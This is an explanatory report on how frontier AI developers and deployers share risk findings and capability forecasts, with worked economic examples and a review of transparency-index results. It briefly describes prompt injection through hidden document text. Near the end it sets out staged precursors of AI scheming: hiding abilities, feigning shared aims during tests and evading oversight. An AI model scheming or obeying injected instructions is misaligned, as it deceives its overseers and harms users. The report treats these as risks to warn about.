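# Sharing capability and risk information between frontier AI developers and the companies that build on their models

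## Developers, deployers and what each of them knows

A small number of companies, called developers here, train frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and supply them to others. Many more companies, called deployers, build or run products on another company's model, such as a bank's customer assistant, a tool that drafts contracts or an agent that writes software. Developers know things about their models that a deployer needs to decide whether to use one, for what work and with which precautions. Deployers learn things from daily use that no developer could have found in its own tests. Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a dealing knows something relevant to the other's decision that the other does not know.

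Much of what developers know consists of risk findings and capability forecasts. A risk finding is a result from testing or use about how a model fails, how people can misuse it or how it causes harm. A capability forecast is a developer's estimate of what a future model will be able to do and when it will be available. Sharing either with a deployer can change what both companies earn and how much harm third parties suffer. A developer may also have reason to withhold or misrepresent this information, so the subject involves economics and law as well as engineering.

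### The roles in the chain

Between developer and deployer there is often an intermediary, such as a cloud company that hosts the model or a maker of agent software. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes six roles in an AI supply chain: infrastructure, model providers, data providers, intermediaries, the firms that face users, and the users themselves. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the recipient, who experiences what an AI system does without having had any part in producing it. A job applicant whom an AI tool screens out is a recipient. (The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly, for what Reed and colleagues call the user.)

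The AI supply chain is a network in which firms often hold several roles at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps this network from over 13,000 public documents and, after filtering, includes 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. OpenAI runs a research lab, supplies models and deploys its own chatbot. Amazon trains its own models, hosts those of other companies, including Anthropic, and agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Public documents omit private deals, as Cen and colleagues acknowledge, and those deals probably contain most of the terms about sharing information.

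Some deployers also change the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as any actor that modifies another actor's foundation model, whether by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) or by other means such as scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work as an agent. Downstream developers and deployers overlap but are not the same group, because the definition excludes companies that use a model unmodified and includes individuals, academics and malicious actors. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits such changes, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Foundation model developers could hardly make all these modifications themselves,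 since they lack the capacity and the knowledge of each sector.

### One model's route to a product

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an example of how the decisions are divided. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers it through Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. Suppose a software company wants to use the model in a tool that answers patients' questions for clinics.

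Anthropic trained the model and decided how much of its capability most customers could use. According to AWS's launch post, another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, would answer harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. Only a small group of vetted customers would get Claude Mythos 5, the same model without these limits. Anthropic also required every customer to accept 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs, with human review. AWS, as host, chose where to offer the model first (northern Virginia and Stockholm) and how quickly to open it to its accounts.

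Developers normally have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs, because AWS copies the developers' software into accounts that only AWS operates, as its *Data protection* explains. Fable 5 was an exception at launch, when customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the new setting went live in the same minute as the model, with no advance notice to security teams. The clinic company would have learned on launch day that it might need a new agreement covering health data. Three days after launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model from all users, citing a US export control directive. On July 1, Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored access.

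By November the data terms had changed again. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to Fable models, but AWS carries it out inside its own systems and does not share the content with Anthropic. Customers must switch the setting on before they can use the model. When AWS (2026) announced version 5.1 in September, it described the model as a "Covered Model", a category with additional retention, review and access policies whether customers obtain it through Bedrock or elsewhere.

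Retiring a model involves the developer, the host and the deployer. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months between the day a developer marks a model for retirement and the day it stops working. This applies to models added to Bedrock before September 7, 2026, including Fable 5. For models added later, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* warns that the host's retirement dates can differ from the developer's own. The deployer has to move its product to another model itself.

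The clinic company makes the remaining decisions, which concern its product. It decides whether to accept the terms, what instructions to give the model, which patient records and booking systems to connect, who may use the tool, and whether to launch. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the customer is responsible for its own inputs, its end users' inputs, and the resulting content. AWS may suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not reply to questions about its use.

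### What each side can see

A developer holds a lot of private information simply because it has not published it yet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, lists results from prerelease testing, including software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have completed and a formalised proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The new version also produces output up to 30% faster than version 5.1 and costs less. Anthropic and its testers will have known much of this some time before the announcement, but a deployer that committed to version 5.1 in October would not have known it and would have budgeted on the old price.

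Training choices are even harder for outsiders to see. In many cases, according to *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), outsiders can only infer what a model was trained on from its outputs, and the details become harder to determine once a third party packages the model into software. This is a practical problem for some deployers. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the example of an employer that uses an AI system in hiring and may need to know whether the people in the training data resemble its applicants. Developers also hold private information about failures in internal tests and changes they have planned but not announced.

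Deployers also have information that developers lack. A deployer knows who its users are, what they ask, which tools the model can operate and which answers its staff had to correct. In another of NTIA's cases, the developer of an image generator needs to hear about later adaptations and adverse incidents to act against deepfakes. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) states that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages directly. Estimating how often a worried parent's question about an overdose will trigger Anthropic's health safeguard in the clinic tool may need both companies' knowledge. Anthropic knows how the safeguard separates a harmful prompt from an ordinary one, and the clinic company knows what patients ask.

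Modifying a model widens the gap. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training, so a downstream developer can break a safeguard without meaning to or noticing. Modification can also make a model more capable at little cost. They draw on a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, in which most of the techniques for improving a finished model raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training. No developer can test for every such change in advance, and a deployer that can only send requests to the model through an API may be unable to examine or repair what it has altered. Williams and colleagues conclude that regulation should require the original developers to guard against risky modifications, with voluntary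 guidance for both sides. They add that duties on downstream developers may be warranted if those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason firms keep risk knowledge to themselves, but they also describe two situations in which a firm has no knowledge to share. The firm may have created a risk without realising it, or the risk may arise only when several firms' technologies interact, and so first appear in use. Not every deployer knows what to ask for, either. *LLMs in the Real World* observes that an engineer can easily assume a large company has released a product because it "works", without a clear idea of what working would mean for AI software.

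### Where interests meet and where they part

Developers and deployers share some interests. When a product works, the deployer keeps its customers and the developer keeps earning money from their usage, while a public failure embarrasses both companies. A developer that hopes for years of business with a deployer therefore has some reason to warn it against a bad use of the model.

The way developers charge weakens that reason. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one), whether or not the answers are right. Developers earn money even earlier from fine-tuning. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data. In that arrangement, the developer supplies the computing power and is paid for it while the work is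 under way. The deployer profits later, and only if people will pay for its product.

Concern for reputation can encourage a developer to share risk information or discourage it. A developer with thousands of deployers may lose little when one product fails quietly, whereas a risk finding shared with one customer could leak and cost it sales to all of them. Rivalry also makes developers cautious, because a developer with its own chatbot competes with some of the companies it supplies, and other developers may be among its customers. Cen and colleagues record that ByteDance, itself a model developer, has used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence. Anything OpenAI tells customers about a weakness or a forthcoming model may therefore reach a competitor. Deployers also have reasons to say little, since usage records can show a developer which products are worth copying. Chris Farris,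 a security researcher quoted by InfoQ, objected to Fable 5's first data terms because Bedrock had been a neutral place where developers could not use customers' data for their own purposes.

Developers and deployers can shift liability for failures by contract. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service may include an indemnity, in which either party promises to cover the other's losses. A company has less to lose by staying silent about a failure if its contract protects it from the cost.

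Outside harm is loss that falls on people other than the developer and the deployer. Neither company has to take this loss into account unless the law or bad publicity makes it costly to them. The people affected may not know that an AI system is involved, as NTIA points out, and so may never make a claim. Two companies could tell each other everything and still agree on a product that leaves the public worse off. An arrangement as a whole should therefore be judged by welfare, which is the combined gains of the developer, the deployer and outsiders, minus their losses.

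### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A deployer is considering a model that has a 0.4 probability of being reliable enough for its product. The developer knows whether the model is reliable enough, but the deployer knows only the probability. If the deployer uses the model, it pays the developer a fee of 30. After the fee, the deployer gains 100 if the model is reliable and loses 100 if it is not. Outsiders lose 80 if an unreliable model is deployed.

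Without further information, the deployer expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 from going ahead. So it declines, and everyone gets 0, even in the 40% of cases where the product would have worked.

If the deployer learns whether the model is reliable before deciding, it deploys only a reliable model, which happens 40% of the time. Its expected gain is 0.4 × 100 = 40, the developer's is 0.4 × 30 = 12, and outsiders lose nothing, so welfare is 52. If the developer could always convince the deployer that the model is reliable, whether or not it is, the developer would gain 30 every time. The deployer's expected gain would return to −20, and outsiders would expect to lose 0.6 × 80 = 48.

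| Expected result | Developer | Deployer | Outsiders | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information, deployer declines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployer learns the truth | 12 | 40 | 0 | 52 |
| Deployer always deploys | 30 | −20 | −48 | −38 |

The deployer's threshold for deploying a model also differs from the public's. The deployer breaks even when the probability that the model is reliable is 0.5. Deploying a reliable model adds 130 to welfare (the deployer's 100 plus the fee), and deploying an unreliable one subtracts 150 (the losses of 100 and 80, less the fee), so deployment raises expected welfare only when that probability is above 150/280, or about 0.54. Between the two thresholds, a deployer acting on honest but incomplete information would deploy the model and reduce expected welfare.

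In practice, a developer's tests rarely settle whether a model will be reliable in a particular product, because reliability also depends on the deployer's users and tools. But the two companies' interests conflict even when the developer's knowledge is imperfect. The developer's payoff is 30 from a deployer that always believes it, 12 from an informed deployer, and 0 from one that declines. A deployer that understands this has reason to doubt the developer even when the developer is telling the truth.

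## Risk findings: what deployers need and what they are given

The invented example reduces a developer's knowledge to whether the model is reliable enough for the product. Real risk findings are more varied. A developer may know that a model performs worse in some languages or that an attacker can get around one of its safeguards, and these findings help a deployer with different decisions.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) lists the kinds of information that a deployer may need. Schnurr wrote it for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The EU's AI Act places duties on makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that analyse job applications. For several of these duties, Schnurr worked out what the suppliers of models, data and other components might have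 to tell the maker of the finished system. He presents the resulting categories as initial proposals, but most cover things any careful deployer would ask about, whether or not the law applies to its product.

### What each kind of finding is for

A deployer first needs to know what a model is for and how it fails. Under risk management, Schnurr lists the model's intended purpose, the types of risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that the supplier has identified, the measures it has taken against them, and the scope of its tests. This information helps a deployer decide whether to use the model for a task. If the clinic company learned that a model sometimes confuses doses for adults and children, it could limit its tool to appointments and general advice. The scope of testing matters because a developer that reports no problem in some area may not have tested for one.

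Information about a model's data helps a deployer judge whether the model suits the people who will use the product. Schnurr's categories include the type and general content of the data, the supplier's quality checks and bias corrections, the gaps it found, and the results of any bias assessments. He suggests that suppliers report these separately for training, validation and testing data. A clinic company that found few children's cases in the test data could run its own tests on them before launch, or restrict the tool to adults.

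For accuracy, Schnurr lists a model's average performance, how much it varies between inputs, over time and across settings, and how the supplier measured it. The variation can matter more than the average. Suppose a model answers 99% of questions correctly in English and 79% in Portuguese. If four-fifths of the test questions are in English, its average is 95%, but a clinic whose patients mostly write in Portuguese would see accuracy much closer to 79%. If the clinic knew this, it could launch in English first or have staff check the Portuguese answers. Schnurr points out that a deployer can test the finished product independently, but the developer's results help the deployer find the cause of a weakness.

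He also includes events that can worsen performance and errors that can arise in the model or its surroundings. A deployer can use these to set limits on how the product runs and to decide what to monitor. For example, if a model becomes less accurate in long conversations, the clinic tool could hand the patient over to a nurse after a set number of messages.

Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, and knowing about them helps a deployer decide which tools and data to connect. If hidden text in an uploaded document can make a model follow an attacker's instructions, the clinic company could still let its tool read documents but prevent it from changing bookings or opening other patients' records. Schnurr considers information about vulnerabilities particularly sensitive, since attackers could use it too. Vulnerabilities and their remedies may also emerge after launch,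 so a deployer needs a way to hear about them quickly.

To decide what safeguards to add, a deployer needs to know what the developer's safeguards do, how well they work and what weakens them. Evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training, for example, can help it decide whether to fine-tune and which tests to repeat afterwards. Safeguards can also affect harmless users, so the clinic company would have had to check the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in place of Fable 5.

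To decide when to move to a new version and how much to retest, deployers need to hear about updates, patches, and significant changes in a model's purpose, risks, limitations or vulnerabilities. Schnurr recommends that any published information state which versions it covers. Otherwise, a deployer could rely on a test result for a model it no longer uses.

A deployer can't easily learn about incidents at other customers by itself. Schnurr suggests that suppliers share serious incidents connected to their product, including those in other companies' systems, along with corrective measures and recall decisions. A deployer that heard about such an incident could look for the same fault in its own records, return to an earlier version or suspend the product. Public databases only partly help, because they rely largely on user reports. One of them, the AI Incident Database, recorded 362 incidents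 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The increase partly reflects wider use of AI, and the total doesn't show how often a particular deployer's model fails.

When something goes wrong, the deployer has to find out whether the model or its own software caused the problem. Logs can help, but Schnurr notes that a company using a model through an API typically has no access to the supplier's logs. He proposes that suppliers disclose whether such logs exist and share relevant ones when a customer suspects a risk.

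A deployer with all this information would still have to test its own product because, as Schnurr warns, AI agents working together may behave in ways that none of the models would alone.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information developers make public. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use and effects after release. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, each on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public sources, and an AI agent ran a parallel search. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an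 average of 9.7 points.

On average, companies met 32% of the indicators on risks and 40% of those on capabilities. The gap in basic testing and reporting was much larger. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Other indicators brought the two averages closer together. Two companies published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the capability tests, and none reported how far the test questions overlap with the training data, which lowered the capabilities average. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, which raised the risk average.

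Scores for five frontier developers show how much the risk information deployers receive varies by company. Each score in the table is the share of indicators the company met in the areas closest to a deployer's needs.

| Area | Average of all 13 | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 40% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks | 32% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
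| Safeguards in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Safeguards for products built on it | 75% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| Release and versions | 69% | 75% | 88% | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 71% | 0% |

Unlike most of the companies, Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on risks than on capabilities. In most of these areas, however, companies more often described what they had done than showed how well it worked. Eight of the 13 listed the safeguards they had added after a model's initial training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how effective theirs were. No company published what outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Deployers need the results to decide whether to build a filter of their own, because a list of safeguards shows only that the developer already has one.

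All 13 companies published a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no public rules for how they handle new versions and retire old ones. Wan and colleagues warn that deployers may then struggle to tell what has changed in a new model or to make sure they are using the right version. Amazon has since improved, at least as a host, because AWS publishes notice periods for retiring models on Bedrock.

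The average overall score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, partly because the test was stricter, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Some also stopped disclosing information they had once published. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

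The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated it as current in October. The models have changed a great deal since that edition, which scored Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely followed ranking. The Index's results are therefore better evidence of how companies behaved in 2025 than of what they publish about current models.

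The Index also measures only public information. A developer may tell a large customer more under a confidentiality agreement, and a low score does not rule this out. Demand from business customers does seem to matter, though. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as much on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building on a model takes on some of its risks and so may look for assurances about its data, tests and safeguards. (One of the companies that declined to take part gave the opposite view, that this type of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on enterprise customers.)

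IBM met every indicator on risks and scored 95 overall, so publishing this much is possible. But its Granite model is not at the frontier, and IBM put the cost of building it at about $10 million. A company with a more valuable model may think it has more to lose by describing it. Wan and colleagues add that risk reports could expose a developer to lawsuits, while good capability results help sell its model.

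### Which statements a deployer can act on

Deployers can look first for risk findings in the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. They need to find the statements that could affect their decisions. A description of a specific failure and the conditions in which it occurs can change a product's design, but a statement that the model passed a safety test is less useful than it sounds.

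The invented example shows why. The model has a 0.4 probability of being reliable, and the deployer breaks even at 0.5. Suppose the developer reports that the model passed a test that 90% of reliable models pass. If 30% of unreliable models also pass, the probability that this one is reliable rises to

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54, or about 0.67,

and the deployer should go ahead. If 70% of unreliable models pass, the probability is 0.36 / 0.78, or about 0.46, and the deployer should still decline. The developer would make exactly the same statement in both cases. To act on it, the deployer has to know how good the test is at catching unreliable models, and in this example it should ignore any test that more than 60% of them pass.

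The public needs a slightly better test than the deployer does. If more than 52% of unreliable models pass, deploying every model that passes reduces expected welfare. If between 52% and 60% of them pass, the deployer would still choose to deploy a model that passed, even though doing so would leave society worse off on average.

Developers rarely publish enough for a deployer to make this kind of judgement. Wan and colleagues found that companies often said little about how they ran their evaluations, and only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed the overlap between test questions and training data, so a deployer could not tell how much of a high capability score came from questions the model had been trained on.

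Another difficulty is that some statements concern the developer's decision, not the deployer's. Seven of the 13 companies published risk thresholds, which define when a risk is low enough for normal use, when it calls for extra checks and when it is unacceptable. A statement that a model falls below a threshold for helping to make biological weapons explains why the developer was willing to release it. The public has good reason to want that information, but it does not help the clinic company decide whether the model can answer questions about asthma.

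In a statement quoted by Wan and colleagues, Google describes releasing models in stages, from internal testing to trusted outside testers and then a small portion of its users. But Google qualifies this with "as appropriate" and writes that the process "may start" internally. A deployer therefore could not infer from the statement which stages a particular model had gone through, though it could reasonably ask Google whether it can become an outside tester.

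Material about a specific use is easier to apply. OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card about sensitive conversations, which Wan and colleagues cite as an example of OpenAI disclosing significantly more than Anthropic about effects on mental health after release. Such findings could help the clinic company decide how to test a model on messages from distressed patients and when to involve staff. By contrast, the Fermat proof that Anthropic announced with Fable 5.2 provides very little evidence of how the model would deal with a patient.

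Companies choosing AI products have so little access to training methods or model internals that they often have to rely on documentation and the performance they can observe. Help Net Security, reporting on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, says this makes testing during integration and monitoring after launch more important. Each deployer then has to pay for tests that the developer may already have run.

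### What vendors tell public agencies

Deployers' own customers ask them for similar information. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what companies disclose about the AI products they sell to US state and local governments. Many of these companies are deployers, since they build on other companies' models. The study provides only indirect evidence about what developers tell deployers, but it shows what deployers can pass on to their customers.

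The vendors had filled in the AI FactSheet, a form from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies. Its 23 open-ended questions cover what a system is for, how the vendor developed it, what data it uses and how well it performs. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms from 1 to 3 for how much relevant information they contained, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit group.

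Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score for intended use and limitations. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it collected its dataset "with proprietary methods". On performance, 21 forms contained no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so an agency could not easily compare products.

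Even the numbers were often hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which leaves a buyer to guess what the questions were and what counted as accurate. Another reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. An agency could use that figure to decide whether to run a trial, but it would still need to know how many mistakes the reports contained.

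The interviews help explain these answers. Agencies wanted the form to help them judge quality and risk, though some admitted they might lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. Vendors often saw it as a chance to advertise, understandably, since the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry where potential customers may first come across a product. They also worried that competitors could read their answers. Both sides valued the form as a way to start a working relationship. One agency's privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use it as a "gotcha".

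Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that agencies should use the forms to begin a conversation and rely on independent audits, pilots and tests to evaluate a product. They suspect that other systems based on companies' own reports have similar weaknesses. Their sample is small and covers a voluntary form that vendors expected the public to see, so a mandatory or confidential form might produce different answers. The researchers also volunteered with the coalition, so they saw the process closely but were less detached from it. Their scores measure how informative the answers were, not whether they were true.

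Vendors that built on models such as GPT-4 told the researchers that they could not answer questions about the original training data, its licensing or the model's internals because they did not have the information. Some used the form to explain where their responsibility ended. Several suggested replacing parts of it with standard options for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". Vendors would then not have to answer questions about someone else's model, but an agency would still learn only what the developer had chosen to disclose.

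## Capability forecasts and notice of coming models

Deployers have to plan for future models as well as existing ones, because a product can take months to build and a new model may make it pointless, cheaper to run, or possible for the first time. A developer usually knows more than its customers about its next model, but it can still be wrong about what the model will do and when customers will get it.

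### How a developer sees ahead

Developers forecast capabilities partly from scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance. A developer can train several small models, measure how performance improves with more computing power and data, and extend the curve to a much larger model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that the length of a training run, its computing power and the size of its dataset should be in some proportion to one another. Someone who knew all three could check whether a developer's forecast was plausible, but customers rarely know any of them. Belfield also warns that scaling laws are inexact and that training runs can produce surprises. A curve that predicts a model's average error may also be of little use for predicting how well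 the model does a particular job, such as reading a doctor's referral letter.

Once training is under way, the developer can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. It can then measure some of the capabilities it had to forecast before, although later training can still change how the model behaves.

The developer learns most about a model by using it internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, and that the model made them four times as productive on average. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour. No customer could run such a test before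 a model's release. But a developer's staff mostly write software and do research, so their experience is a better guide for a company that sells programming tools than for the clinic company.

The developer also makes some of the decisions it is forecasting, such as when to release a model, what to charge for it and when to withdraw the old one.

### What a useful forecast contains

A deployer can act on a forecast that specifies a task, a level of performance, a date and a probability. Suppose the clinic company is considering a feature that turns referral letters into bookings. A useful forecast would give a 50% probability that, by the end of March, a model available to all customers will turn 95% of such letters into correct bookings without extra software. If a developer promises only a "much more capable" model next year, the clinic company cannot tell whether to start work, and nobody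 can later check whether the forecast was right.

The date should be the day this particular deployer can use the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a limited set of organisations got it first and other paying users followed within days (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI had already delayed the model because of its cyber capability. The capability level should also include cost, since a model that can do a task only at ten times the affordable price does not threaten the deployer's product.

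The cost of using a model can change faster than a deployer's plans. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives results on a general index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, matched the score of GPT-6 Astra, released 75 days earlier, at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. A deployer that spent the autumn building software to reduce its GPT-6 Astra bill could have avoided much of that work with a forecast of the price alone.

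### What a forecast is worth

The value of a forecast depends on whether it would change the deployer's decision. Suppose the referral feature costs 60 to build. It will earn 100 if the next model cannot do the task by itself. If the next model can do it, clinics will have less need for the feature and it will earn only 20. The chances are even. (These figures are invented and separate from those of the reliability example.)

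Without a forecast, the feature earns 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 on average, which equals its cost, so the deployer expects no profit from building it. With a perfect forecast, the deployer builds only when the next model cannot do the task. That happens half the time and brings a profit of 40, so the forecast is worth 0.5 × 40 = 20.

Now suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether or not the next model can do the task. When the developer predicts that the model cannot do it, the feature earns 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 on average, an expected profit of 24. When the developer predicts that it can, the feature would earn only 36 on average, so the deployer does not build it. Each prediction comes up half the time, so the forecast is worth 0.5 × 24 = 12. A deployer would therefore pay up to 8 more for the perfect forecast than for this one, and nothing for a forecast that was right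 half the time.

The same forecast is worth much less to a deployer that is already fairly sure. If the chance that the next model can do the task were only 10%, building would bring an expected profit of 32 without any forecast. A perfect forecast would raise this to 0.9 × 40 = 36, a gain of 4. An 80% accurate forecast would add nothing. Even after a warning that the model can do the task, the probability that it really can would be

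0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31,

and the deployer would still do better to build.

A forecast also loses value as the deployer spends money. Assume even odds again, and that the company has already spent 20 of the 60 when a perfect forecast arrives. Finishing costs another 40 and earns only 20 in the bad case, so a warning saves the company 20 half the time, and the forecast is worth 10. Once the company has spent 40, finishing costs 20 and earns at least 20, so the company has no reason to stop and the forecast is worth nothing. This deployer therefore gains more from a rough estimate at the start of the project than from a perfect forecast near the end.

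All these values depend on the developer being honest. A developer that exaggerated its next model's capabilities to keep customers waiting could lead the deployer to cancel a feature that would have been profitable.

### Time to prepare safeguards

Forecasts also give deployers time to prepare for what a new model might do wrong. An assistant that gives up easily does little damage when it meets a locked patient record. A more persistent model might look for another way in, so the clinic company would want tighter permissions, a log of every action and staff approval for changes to bookings. If this work takes ten weeks and the company hears of the model two weeks before launch, it can either wait eight more weeks, and lose business to competitors that launch sooner, or go ahead without the protections.

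New models can create work even for companies that do not use them. If a coming model is much better at finding software flaws, any company with a patient portal has reason to fix the portal's flaws before attackers can use the model. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed Mythos's significant leap in cyber capabilities, along with detailed test results, before releasing the model. Belfield similarly argues for warning governments before training starts, so that they can prepare cybersecurity and police responses, public services such as schools, and retraining for workers.

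Most of the benefit of such preparation may go to outsiders. The 20 that the clinic company gains from a perfect forecast covers only its own investment, not any harm to patients that an earlier warning would prevent. A developer and a deployer bargaining over a forecast would therefore tend to undervalue it.

### What proposals ask developers to share

Most proposals for sharing information before release build on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before and during training "as appropriate". They also promised to give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, details they could not publish.

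Belfield sets out what a company could share before a large training run. His list includes:

- the expected start and end dates, and the computing power the run will use;
- a description of the training data, such as whether it contains biological sequences;
- the expected capability of the model and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
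- who will test the model, with what support and for how long.

Belfield also includes the location and security of the computing clusters. He thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, since companies already hold the information, and recommends that they publish some of it and give the rest to trusted actors. The dates and expected capability would help a deployer most, but Belfield acknowledges that these are commercially sensitive because competitors could change their own release plans in response. Sharing them privately with selected competitors could also raise problems under competition law. Some deployers compete with their developer, so sharing with them could raise the same problems.

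In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose that developers report a model's progress toward dangerous capabilities in stages. They use the term "red line" for a dangerous capability that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would agree on the simpler skills a model must have before it can reach a red line, which Pistillo and Stix call "precursory capabilities." They compare these to the skills of a burglar, who must be able to hold tools before learning how locks work, and must learn how locks work before opening a vault. The precursors form zones that run from harmless to dangerous. A developer would report each precursor when its tests first detect it, before releasing the model.

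One example is scheming, which means pursuing the wrong goals covertly and strategically. In the mildest zone, a model can reason about itself or achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that it is less likely to succeed if people discover its goals. Later still, it can hide its abilities or pretend to share its developer's aims during tests. Near the red line, it can do this even under strong oversight. Developers and governments would have several warnings before that last stage.

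This approach lets a developer report something it has already measured, but the recipient still has to judge how soon the next stage will follow. The approach also depends on knowing which skills come first, because a model that reached a dangerous capability by an unexpected route would not trigger an early warning. Pistillo and Stix describe their scheming example as illustrative and want more detailed maps.

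They think existing arrangements deliver information too late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card until August. But the early reports in their plan would go to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. These neutral bodies would not compete with developers, and they could protect or even classify the information as a model approached a red line. Institutes in different countries would then share it with each other.

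*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) puts capability forecasts in a "gray area" where the two institutes should decide case by case whether to share them. Forecasts could help countries prepare and agree on the risks, but an estimate of how useful a model would be to criminals could encourage some of them to try to steal it.

Charnock and colleagues focus on models that a developer uses internally for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its infrastructure. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. A developer would report on capabilities by describing how its internal models differ from its public ones in important areas, how they score on a few tests of AI research and software engineering, and the share of its internal computing they use. It would update the report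 after any significant change and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the details.

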